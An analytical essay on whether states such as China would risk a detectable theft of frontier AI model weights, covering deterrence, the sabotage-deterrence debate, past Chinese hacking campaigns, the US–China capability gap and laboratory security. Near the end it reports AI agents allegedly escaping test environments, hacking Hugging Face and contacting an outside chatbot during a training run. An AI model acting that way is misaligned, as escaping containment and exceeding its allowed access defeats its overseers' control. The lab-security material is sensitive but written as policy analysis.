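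A state's decision to steal weights involves several organizations with different interests. An intelligence agency might lose its network of spies, while an AI company would get the model and the foreign ministry would have to deal with the diplomatic protests. The people running the operation probably also estimate *h*. To win approval, they may exaggerate the risk of waiting, or they may understate it to protect their sources. Two agencies with access to the same company might also race each other. Axelrod and Iliev leave out this rivalry and say that their model needs extending to cover more than two holders of cyber resources.

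### Threats against theft

A victim can deter theft through punishment, which raises the cost to the thief, or denial, which lowers the chance of success. With the starting numbers, punishment alone has to raise the cost from 2 to 8 to deter the theft of today's model, while denial alone has to cut the chance of success from 80% to 20%. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025), strategists often consider credible denial more stable and less likely to lead to escalation.

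The essay lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and uses them to criticise a proposal about sabotaging AI projects. The table applies the same conditions to a threat to punish a noisy theft of weights.

| MIRI's condition | How a threat against noisy theft fares |
|---|---|
| The act can't happen without crossing the red line | Good, because taking the weights is the line |
| The defender can monitor the line | Good for noisy theft, poor for hidden theft |
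| The defender can communicate the line clearly | Good, because a weight file is a definite object |
| The thief believes in the defender's capability | Mixed: sanctions and chip controls are available, but sabotage may fail |
| The thief believes in the defender's will | Poor, because punishment is costly and doesn't recover the secret |
| The penalty exceeds the gain | Poor if the thief expects the model to decide the race |
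| The thief responds to costs and benefits | Good, because a noisy theft is a calculated choice |

A drawback of the clear red line is that a state can steal training methods, or train a model on the outputs of an American one, without crossing it. A threat that covers only weights would encourage both.

The weakest part of most threats to punish spying is the defender's willingness to carry them out. Axelrod and Iliev note that vigilant targets often discovered Chinese military espionage, but it continued because many other targets had poor defences. Tom Donilon, the American national security adviser, said in 2013 that resolving cyber security issues would be "key to the future" of relations with China. China denied responsibility and called itself a victim. American officials also conceded that all countries spy on each other, though they said China was unique in stealing foreign technology.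 A government that spies can't easily threaten a severe penalty for spying, since others could demand the same penalty for its own operations.

A victim only has to carry out its threat after deterrence has failed. By then the thief has the weights, and sanctions will hurt the victim's own companies as well as the thief. The remaining reason to punish is to protect the next secret, which matters less if the victim thinks the stolen model was the most important one. If the thief sees a one-in-three chance that the victim will follow through, the penalty must be 24 to produce an expected loss of 8.

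A government might be able to deter the theft of weights. It could say in advance that it regards stealing a model that does its own AI research as close to an attack, and explain how it would respond. The thief would find the threat easier to believe if the penalties, such as cutting off chips, would benefit the victim anyway. But the thief might then expect those restrictions whether or not it steals the weights, in which case they wouldn't deter it.

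### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage each other, and this sabotage is also meant to deter any state from seeking sole control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage would give a lagging state a way to stop the leader without stealing from it.

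MIRI doubts that sabotage can stop a rival's AI development. Developers can restore a version of a model saved before the damage, and attacks on chips are unlikely to reach all of them. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the exercises the essay's author had seen, espionage, cyberattacks and missile strikes slowed AI development but never stopped it. If sabotage only delays a rival, a lagging state still has a reason to steal. Someone who appears to be a co-author of the MAIM proposal commented on a critique of it that stealing weights is arguably a kind of sabotage itself, because it narrows the gap between states.

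Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. Nobody can say which advance should trigger a response, progress may be hard to see, and a victim may not know who attacked it. A state that threatens sabotage may also face a counter-threat. In 2018 the United States said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would risk nuclear retaliation by sabotaging an American project. Stealing weights destroys nothing, and the American warning doesn't clearly cover it, so theft may look safer than sabotage to a lagging state that fears escalation.

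Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that any lead in superintelligence would last, partly because China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. A Chinese planner who agreed that China could very likely do so would give *h* a low value and feel little pressure to steal early.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because states would act against a dangerous project before it succeeded. That answers the objection to MAIM, but a government that wants to deter theft still has to know who stole the weights before it can punish anyone.

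They also respond to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three RAND researchers who argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that even a credible threat of sabotage may fail, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The same argument applies to theft. If the only penalty is that the victim disables the stolen copy, the thief ends up roughly where it would have been without stealing. Sabotage makes the weights less valuable but leaves the thief little worse off for trying, so a thief that thinks the sabotage might fail will still try.

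Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful without stopping a project, because they lead a rival to spend resources on protection and avoid the riskiest methods. Their main example of a line to defend is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without human help. A state that stole a model to run such a fleet would make itself a target. But the threat works only if the victim can see what the thief does with the copy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a stable system of sabotage threats requires each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to do damage. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than the deterrence proposal suggests.

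Until states agree to inspections, they would have to rely largely on spies to observe each other. Spies who can report on a laboratory's progress may also be able to help steal its weights, so a government can't easily allow this spying and still prevent theft.

Better security could also make the rivalry more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

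A state that fears being shut out is also harder to deter from theft. The starting calculation assigns a value of zero to ending up without the weights, apart from any penalty. If the state's leaders instead see staying behind as a disaster worth −10, the threshold for waiting falls from 40% to about 22%, and the penalty needed to deter the theft of today's model doubles from 8 to 16.

Some strategists would rather reduce states' fear of being second than add to the threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Neither proposal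 is mainly about theft. But if states believed they could survive being second, stolen weights would be worth less to them, and smaller threats could be enough to protect those weights.

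## Past espionage: how often states planned to be noticed

If states weigh secrecy against speed as the decision analysis assumes, some should already have launched espionage operations that they expected the victim to notice promptly. Many known operations did eventually become noisy, but this is weaker evidence because hackers have little secrecy left to protect once the victim has found them. The planners' expectations at the start are a better test.

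Governments, prosecutors and security companies have described five operations linked to China in enough detail to attempt an answer. The table splits the Microsoft Exchange intrusions in two, because the hackers changed their behaviour sharply in late February 2021.

| Operation | Did the planners expect prompt detection? | What the hackers took | How soon it was useful | What China paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
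| COVID-19 research, 2020 | No sign of it | Mailboxes of American virologists and immunologists | At once | Charges against two men, five years later |
| Multi-year campaign in at least a dozen countries | No sign of it | Trade secrets and research, including work on an Ebola vaccine | Varied | Charges against four hackers |
| Microsoft Exchange, late 2020 to February 2021 | No | Email from selected targets | Over months | Nothing until the second phase |
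| Microsoft Exchange, from 26 February 2021 | Probably | Access to tens of thousands of computers and networks | Only while the access lasted | Joint condemnation by allies, and charges against two men |
| Barracuda email devices, 2022–23 | No, but they had prepared for it | Email, much of it from governments | Over months | Public exposure |
| Microsoft's hosted email, 2023 | No sign of it | Email of more than 500 people | Probably within weeks | Public exposure, though an official review faulted Microsoft |

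Nobody outside China has published the planners' own reasoning, so every entry in the second column is an inference from how the hackers behaved.

### The Exchange intrusions

Exchange is email software that many organisations run on their own servers. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, an April 2026 announcement, alleges that officers of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), a Chinese intelligence service, directed hackers who began exploiting flaws in Exchange in late 2020. At first the hackers broke into only a few servers, according to TechTarget.

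A Taiwanese security firm warned Microsoft about the flaws in Exchange on 5 January 2021. The security writer Bruce Schneier reports in *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* that Microsoft decided on 18 February to release a fix on 9 March. Eight days after that decision, the hackers began breaking into Exchange servers en masse. An executive at the security firm Proofpoint told The Japan Times (2021) that it was almost as though they "knew their window of opportunity was about to close".

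The hackers may well have known that a fix was coming. Microsoft gives up to 82 security companies, a few of them Chinese, advance notice of some flaws. It investigated whether one of these partners or an independent researcher had leaked its plan. It then released the fix a week early, on 2 March, which protected some customers but led more hackers to rush to attack the rest. At least ten groups were soon attacking Exchange servers.

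Estimates of the damage vary widely. A former American official counted at least 60,000 victims by early March, while the Government of Canada's *Statement on China’s cyber campaigns* (2021) put the number of affected servers at 400,000. The Canadian figure probably includes vulnerable servers that nobody broke into.

Of these cases, the second phase of the Exchange campaign comes closest to a noisy theft. Hackers who break into tens of thousands of servers within days can hardly expect to go unnoticed. By then the opportunity had become almost certain to close soon, and under that condition the decision analysis favors any theft with a positive value over waiting.

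But the hackers had used the flaws quietly for months, and they gave up secrecy only when it was about to become worthless. The Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* instead sacrifice a spy network that OpenBrain has not yet uncovered, for a single operation that they expect to be noticed. The Exchange case therefore supports a narrower prediction, that a state with secret access to an AI company would rush to use it if it learned that the access was about to end.

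In one respect, a rushed theft makes more sense for weights than it did for email servers. Most of what the hackers gained in late February was a way back into each server, which victims could remove once they noticed it, whereas a victim can't take back a stolen weight file.

It is also unclear whether the Chinese state decided to be noisy. The Justice Department describes a network of private Chinese companies that search widely for vulnerable computers to make a profit, and sell others whatever the government doesn't want. Such contractors gain from every extra break-in and don't answer for the diplomatic consequences. An analyst quoted by TechTarget offered several possible motives for the surge, including hiding the real targets among many others, securing access before the fix arrived and making money on the side.

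The indictment contains some evidence of official involvement. On 28 February, two days into the surge, a contractor named Xu Zewei allegedly updated an MSS officer on his successful break-ins, and the officer told him to get a list of other successful intrusions from a second officer. If that is true, at least two officers were keeping track of the campaign while it was at its noisiest, although they may not have had approval from anyone senior.

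### Preparing for discovery without expecting it

The Barracuda intrusions stayed hidden for more than seven months, although their last weeks look noisy. Barracuda sells devices that screen incoming email, and it hired the security company Mandiant to investigate after finding hackers in them. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) dates the first break-ins to 10 October 2022, and CISA (2023) gives the same month. Barracuda discovered them on 19 May 2023. The hackers had made their emails look like ordinary spam, probably so that nobody would investigate.

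Barracuda began sending out fixes on 21 May. From 22 to 24 May the hackers worked quickly against victims in at least 16 countries, using altered tools to keep their access. A second surge in early June was the most intense activity of the campaign, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day*.

Mandiant, quoted in SC Magazine, concluded that the group had built tools in advance to stay inside its most valuable targets "should the campaign be compromised". The group used them selectively. It had broken into roughly 5% of Barracuda's devices, and it put one of its most persistent programs on only about 2.6% of those. It seems to have accepted losing most of its access while trying to keep its access to the most valuable targets.

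The planners had prepared for the possibility of discovery. They would probably not have gone ahead if they had been certain that Barracuda would find them within a month, because an operation that collects email is worth little if it ends so soon. Similarly, evidence that spies had prepared for exposure when stealing from an AI company would not by itself mean that they intended a noisy theft.

The theft of COVID-19 research is a better test of the claim that states steal more noisily when what they steal will lose its value quickly. The Justice Department says that Xu reported in February 2020 that he had got into the network of a university in Texas, and that an MSS officer told him three days later which researchers' mailboxes to open. The hackers went after particular mailboxes even though vaccine research was extremely urgent and any secret in it was likely to be out of date within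 months.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that urgency alone makes a state accept detection, because the planners of the five operations did not have to choose between speed and secrecy. Mailboxes are small enough to copy both quickly and quietly, but frontier weights are so large that copying them quickly makes detection more likely.

### What the culprits paid

In March 2021, soon after Microsoft disclosed the Exchange intrusions, Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, said that China would pay close attention to the American response, according to Breaking Defense's *CISA Strongly Urges Patches As Widespread Exchange Server Hacking Continues* (2021).

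The White House responded on 19 July, four and a half months after the disclosure. *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) blamed hackers affiliated with the MSS, with a high degree of confidence, and said that officials had raised the matter with Beijing. The Justice Department announced charges against four MSS hackers the same day, but for the separate multi-year campaign that included the Ebola research. The White House said much of this activity was in "stark contrast" to China's promises not to steal secrets for commercial advantage, so those promises had apparently done little to stop it.

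The United States blamed China for the Microsoft hack and other cyber schemes but imposed no sanctions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US blames China for Microsoft hack and other cyber schemes*. The Nation Thailand's *U.S., allies accuse China of hacking Microsoft and condoning other cyberattacks* attributed this restraint to the allies' deep business ties with China. Some allies criticised China more forcefully than others (Lemert and Runde, 2021), although NATO criticised Chinese hacking for the first time.

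The next penalty took four more years. Italian police arrested Xu in Milan in July 2025, and Italy extradited him to the United States in April 2026. He faces nine counts, the most serious carrying up to 20 years in prison, and is presumed innocent. His co-defendant is still at large. Whatever the verdict, most of the penalty falls on a contractor. The Chinese state loses little beyond his services and perhaps other contractors' willingness to travel.

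The United States punished Russia more severely for the SolarWinds intrusions, which were discovered in December 2020. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in a software update that as many as 18,000 customers downloaded, and then concentrated on valuable government and technology networks. In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and sanctioned Russian technology companies, partly in response to Russian interference in American elections. The Exchange campaign did more indiscriminate damage but drew a milder response, which suggests that the penalty depends heavily on who the culprit is. The United States had much less trade to lose with Russia than with China.

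This record is moderately good evidence for the assumption that a thief can bear the retaliation. China has repeatedly stolen valuable information from American organisations, and the public penalties have been small and slow. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has Agent-2 running well about a month after the theft. A public accusation after four and a half months would therefore come when the stolen model was already in use, and an arrest after four years would probably come too late to matter.

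The evidence is weaker for the theft of a model that Washington considered decisive. None of the five operations took anything that American officials would have compared to a strategic weapon. A government that tolerated the theft of emails might still cut off chip supplies over the theft of an AI that does research. American agencies may also have retaliated in secret for some of these intrusions, in which case China faced more consequences than the public knows about.

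### Second chances

More than a week after Microsoft released a fix for the Exchange vulnerabilities, nearly a third of vulnerable customers had not installed it. At the end of March 2021, hundreds of computers in the United States still contained programs that let the hackers back in. The Justice Department got a court's permission to remove the programs itself and announced the operation in April.

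Barracuda did better at stopping new break-ins, and Mandiant found no new victims of the flaw after 20 May 2023. But the hackers kept access to a few of the devices they already controlled, and Barracuda eventually told affected customers to replace the hardware.

In 2023, two years after the Exchange campaign publicly embarrassed Microsoft, another group linked to China used a stolen digital signing key to forge credentials for the company's hosted email. The group read mail at 22 organisations, and its victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. TechTarget reported that a Department of Homeland Security review board blamed a "cascade" of errors at Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate.

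These cases weaken the assumption that a thief gets only one chance. In each of them, detection closed the route the hackers had used, but slowly and incompletely, and other routes stayed open. A Chinese planner who knew this history would have little reason to believe that stealing Agent-1 in 2026 would make every later model impossible to steal.

However, an AI company should be able to react faster than thousands of schools, town offices and small firms, especially with help from the White House. The Exchange and Barracuda fixes also dealt with one flaw each, while OpenBrain's limit on outgoing data hampers every theft over the network.

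The hackers in the email cases also had more reason to fight for continued access than a weight thief would. New emails arrive every day, but a thief who already has a good model needs to return only when there is a much better one.

### What the public record leaves out

All five operations became public, but RAND warns that most operations by the best-resourced states never do. For example, American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a press report that RAND cites, and the public has probably heard of very few of them.

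This bias should make noisy operations overrepresented among known cases, because victims nearly always notice a noisy operation and often miss a hidden one. Suppose 5% of all operations were noisy from the start, and the public learned of 80% of those and 10% of the hidden ones. Noisy operations would then make up about 30% of known cases. So if none of the five operations was noisy from the start, noisy operations are probably a small share of the total.

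Five cases can't establish much more than that. Even if 30% of known operations were noisy from the start, a random group of five would include no noisy ones about one time in six. These five also aren't random, since investigators have linked all of them to China and prosecutors accuse the same man of taking part in two. Victims can also keep quiet about a theft they notice, so a noisy theft could stay out of the public record.

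The record contains even fewer cases of a state stealing a complete strategic asset at once. Stolen emails and trade secrets usually become valuable as they accumulate over months or years. The closest parallel is probably the theft of background-check files from the US Office of Personnel Management, which the agency disclosed in 2015. Hackers copied records on about 21.5 million people, many of whom held or had applied for security clearances. As with weights, the complete set was far more useful to a foreign intelligence service than a sample would have been. But the files would keep their value for decades, so the thieves had no reason to hurry, and they took data over several months without being noticed.

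States do carry out operations that they expect the victim to notice within hours, but they do so for money. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea five days later. The transfers were visible on a public ledger, so the thieves could not have expected to hide the loss. The theft was worth roughly two to four times North Korea's alleged annual spending on cyber operations, which RAND cites as $400 million to $800 million.

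The victim of the Bybit theft could not simply take back what it had lost, and the same would be true of a theft of weights. But the Bybit thieves still had to launder the money while investigators followed it, whereas a state with stolen weights can start using them on its own computers. The bigger difference is how much the culprit could lose. North Korea was already under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world, so the United States had little left to take away. China still depends on foreign chips and sells a great deal to the countries that would impose the penalties.

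## Present conditions: the lead, the value of stolen weights and laboratory security

China's past operations show what it has risked to steal emails and trade secrets. Whether it would risk more for weights depends on how much a stolen copy would advance its AI and how long American laboratories will stay vulnerable. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of the gain. There is much less evidence on vulnerability, because laboratories publish little about how they guard their weights.

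### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of AI has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* also gives about seven months, and 80,000 Hours estimates six and a half.

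A small difference in scores can take months to make up, so reports that compare scores can make the gap sound much smaller. In April, Caixin Global (2026) described the two countries' best models as near parity because Stanford University's AI Index put them only 2.7% apart. On Epoch's index, a leading American model scored about 152 points at the end of 2025 and the frontier gains 14 points a year, so a lag of seven months is a difference of about 8 points, or 5%.

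The lag in months also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months and 8 points behind on average. But at a rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would amount to about seven months.

The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* why estimates of the open-weight lag can differ. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a trailing model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. An analyst has to match it with the next leading model above or below, or fit a smooth line through each series and compare the lines. scaling01 prefers to compare lines, which would probably put the lag nearer seven months than four.

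All these figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies in both countries have unreleased models, so the gap between the best internal ones could be wider or narrower.

### How quickly a stolen model goes out of date

The best American model doesn't stay the best for long. In Epoch AI's record of the frontier, OpenAI's o1 passed o1-mini after 96 days, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 after another 104, and OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini only 16 days later. A stolen top model would have stayed the best for about ten weeks on average. But the last two changes of leader raised the top score by only about two points each, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores.

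China would care more about how long the copy stayed ahead of its own models, which would be about seven months given the average lag. If the copy's value fell steadily to zero over that time, it would lose about 14% of its starting value each month. In the decision analysis, a noisy theft was better than a hidden one whenever the loss exceeded about 2.2% a month, so a close follower does have a reason to copy quickly.

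China has much less reason to wait for a better model if the American lead stays at seven months. The next American model will then also be about seven months ahead of China's best, and stealing it will gain China no more than stealing the current one. China should therefore steal at once or not at all, unless it expects each month of lead to become more valuable. *AI 2027* assumes that it will, because AI does a growing share of the research in its scenario.

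### How much AI speeds up research

Epoch's index shows little sign that a month's lead is becoming more valuable. The frontier has risen at a steady rate since September 2024, and it would probably have risen faster over time if AI had made AI research several times faster.

That line is still consistent with a moderate speed-up. Dean forecast that the leading American company's AI R&D multiplier would rise from 1.3 to 2 during 2026. Because the multiplier applies to only half of progress, the overall pace would rise from 1.15 to 1.5 times normal. An index that had been gaining 14 points a year would then gain about 17 over 2026. The 90% confidence interval for a single model's score is often 3 to 5 points wide, so the difference could easily go undetected in a year of data.

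The index would clearly show the multiplier of 5 that Dean forecast for April 2027, which would triple the overall pace. It is also an imperfect test, because nobody knows whether equal amounts of research produce equal gains in points, and changes in computing power affect it too. But the evidence for a large speed-up so far is weak, and so is the evidence that a thief would get one.

### What a copy would gain in months

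The gain from a theft is roughly the stolen model's lead over China's own, in months, minus the time needed to copy the stolen model and get it running. The table assumes that setup takes one month, as in *AI 2027*, and that a hidden theft takes six months, as in the decision analysis. The unreleased model is illustrative, and the table assumes that the laboratory finishes it three months before release.

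| Stolen model | China's lag behind it | Gain from a quick theft | Gain from a six-month hidden theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, smallest lag since 2023 | 4 months | 3 months | None |
| Released, average lag | 7 months | 6 months | None |
| Released, largest lag | 14 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| Unreleased, average lag | 10 months | 9 months | 3 months |

If a state trailed by the average lag and took six months to copy a released model, its own laboratories would catch up just as it got the copy running. That is a good argument for stealing weights quickly, although an insider who could carry the files out of the building might do so both quickly and without being detected.

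These gains last only until China's own models catch up, unless the stolen model also speeds up China's research. Dean forecasts multipliers of 2 for the American company and 1.5 for the Chinese one in December 2026. If the stolen model raised China's multiplier from 1.5 to 2 for six months, its overall pace would rise from 1.25 to 1.5 times normal, and it would gain about a month and a half of ordinary progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out in a footnote that weights would also reveal some of the methods behind them.

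A month and a half is little to gain in exchange for a spy network, and even that estimate relies on a forecast that Epoch's index doesn't confirm. The stronger motive in late 2026 would be to get the model half a year early, for hacking or other military uses. 80,000 Hours calls Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and reports that people expect China to have an equal within months. Leaders who feared what the United States might do in those months could think a theft worthwhile even if it added nothing to their research.

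### Whether China has the chips

The usefulness of a stolen model is limited by how many copies the thief can run. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, while Transformer puts the advantage at about ten times. Even if no other country had any AI chips, those ratios would give China only 6% or 9% of the world's total. *AI 2027* put China's share at about 12% in mid-2026, which was probably too high.

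Chinese executives also describe a shortage of advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American bans on these chips and had never been money.

The chip shortage would limit China's use of stolen weights less if it pooled its chips. Suppose one American laboratory has a fifth of all American chips, and China has a sixteenth as many chips as the United States. A single Chinese project with all of the country's chips would have about a third as many as the laboratory. If ten Chinese companies shared them equally, each would have about a thirtieth as many. The single project could do a good deal of research with a stolen model, but each of the ten companies would struggle to run enough copies to matter.

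China is nevertheless only about seven months behind the frontier, closer than one would expect from its chips. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms added roughly another threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, for a combined gain of about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a country with American algorithms and a tenth of the American chips should be about ten months behind, and one with a sixteenth of the chips about twelve.

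Part of the explanation is that American companies split their chips among several competing laboratories and use many of them to serve customers. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users each week as the chatbot from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has each month. The largest American training runs may therefore use closer to five times the computing power of the largest Chinese ones, which would explain a seven-month lag even if both countries' algorithms were equally good. These figures are rough, but they suggest that American methods are not much better. Chinese companies must already be inventing or copying most of the methods they need.

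### Cheaper routes to the same gain

American officials believe that much of the copying happens through distillation. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) reports that three American agencies named DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, in their September accusation. Anthropic has separately said that DeepSeek used Claude to improve its own model.

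Both governments have something to lose from an open quarrel over this. A Chinese company caught distilling a model faces blocked accounts and public criticism, and it can try again under other names. But the White House would find it much harder to ignore the theft of a model that a company had refused to release.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen methods could also let an adversary make years of progress in less time. They cite a rate of improvement that halves the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, seven months of American algorithmic progress is worth about 1.8 times as many chips. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that stolen methods would be worth ten times as many, which would require about 27 months of progress at the same rate.

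Averages understate the value of a rare breakthrough, though. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. DeepSeek matched o1 within about a month, and a thief who learned of the next such idea in time would have little need to steal weights.

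Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so any government can download a model that is perhaps four to seven months behind the American frontier. This weakens the case for theft by a country with no leading developers, which would otherwise gain the most from it. Russia, which tries to steal Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, could now get most of a frontier model's abilities by downloading a Chinese model, though not those of an unreleased model.

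A rival can also legally hire researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more of them now stay there to work. Dean thinks around 1,000 people at a leading American company could probably reproduce important secrets from memory, so a rival that recruits a few of them gets part of what it would otherwise have to steal.

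None of these routes gives a state an unreleased model like Agent-2. But they let it come close to matching any publicly available model with far less risk, so the case for noisy theft narrows to unreleased models.

### Known spying on AI companies

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. He had been arrested in March 2024. Of the public cases of theft from AI companies, this one has the clearest link to China, and it involved documents rather than model weights.

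An outsider also broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. OpenAI said the hacker reached only chat channels open to the whole company. Aschenbrenner, then an employee, had written an internal memo that year called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and shared it with some board members after the intrusion.

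The most recent case involves a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It had been there for about two days, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations.

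Prosecutors allege that he asked AI chatbots for help building and hiding the device (Los Angeles Times, *Here's what we know about the man*, 2026). NDTV reported that a member of the Saudi royal family was often in touch with him and wanted to hire him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia. In November prosecutors added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). His lawyer denies that he was working for a foreign power, and no court has ruled on the charge. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

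If the allegations are true, an insider at one of the most likely targets for weight theft sought conversations and documents rather than weights. He may have had no access to the weights, but recordings of executives discussing research and plans would also have been easier to remove and more useful to a country building its own laboratory.

The FBI's director called protecting such technology one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", and the director of national intelligence linked the arrest to the race for superintelligence. The action they announced was the prosecution of one man, which is consistent with the mild response to the Exchange intrusions. But Saudi Arabia is an American partner, so its case is a weak guide to how Washington would treat China.

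Claims that China already has people inside the laboratories are harder to assess. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" of it, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He gave no public evidence. The claim is plausible, because at a company with 1,000 relevant employees, a rate of about two spies per thousand would make it 90% likely that at least one was there. Dean assumed a rate of 0.5%, based on the Manhattan Project, rising to 1% in 2026.

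Coxon also warned that such access would let Beijing steal models at any time. If he is right, China has had the means to steal them and has either held back or stolen something without anyone noticing. Both possibilities count against the idea that a state with such access feels pressed to commit a theft it knows will be detected.

China's intelligence services may be more interested in chips. American officials reportedly believe that a woman close to Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, was recruited to gather information and possibly to press for sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. The allegations are unproven. American investigators are also looking into whether Megaspeed, which bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, smuggled some to China, according to Lebanon24's *After the Nvidia scandal, who protects America's AI secrets?*, an Arabic summary of a Vox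 report.

No case made public by late November 2026 establishes that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier American model, and none of the accusations above alleges it. A hidden theft could have left no public trace, but a noisy one would have alerted the company and probably its government. The lack of a public case is therefore better evidence against a successful noisy theft than against a hidden one.

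### Security at the laboratories

The Reuters investigation describes weaknesses in OpenAI's security. Five people familiar with its practices said that employees had warned leaders and the board since before late 2022 that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Most of the company's code sat in one repository, so anyone with access to the code could read the details of projects they didn't work on. The repository's size may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

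Small groups have shown that these weaknesses can be exploited. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the main code repository. It took them 72 hours. In October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and got into chat channels where staff discuss sensitive model details. Vox reported that this took less than 12 hours. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic user account records.

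Three people working for three days is less effort than RAND allows for a single professional in its OC2 class, so these intrusions are well within the reach of any state. The intruders reached know-how. OpenAI says its main repository does not contain the weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company might reasonably aim for WSL4 on its weights and only the second level for its methods. The break-ins are therefore strong evidence of how easily a state could steal methods, but very weak evidence about the security of the servers that hold the weights.

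OpenAI has been tightening security, though outsiders can't check how much. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, described fingerprint checks and other physical barriers added after the company claimed that Chinese rivals had targeted it. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.

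The larger push to improve security came after July, when OpenAI's own AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then promised more isolated test environments, restricted internet access, tighter controls over model weights and more monitoring, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If OpenAI carries out these measures well, the limits on internet access and the controls over weights will do the most to hamper a noisy theft.

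A later incident suggests that detecting a breach does not guarantee a quick response. California's attorney general alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run reportedly continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. In *AI 2027*, two hours is enough to copy Agent-2. The allegation is untested, and a company would presumably react faster to terabytes of weights leaving its servers than to messages to a chatbot. Still, a planner who read the complaint could reasonably think that a theft that set off alarms might finish before anyone stopped it.

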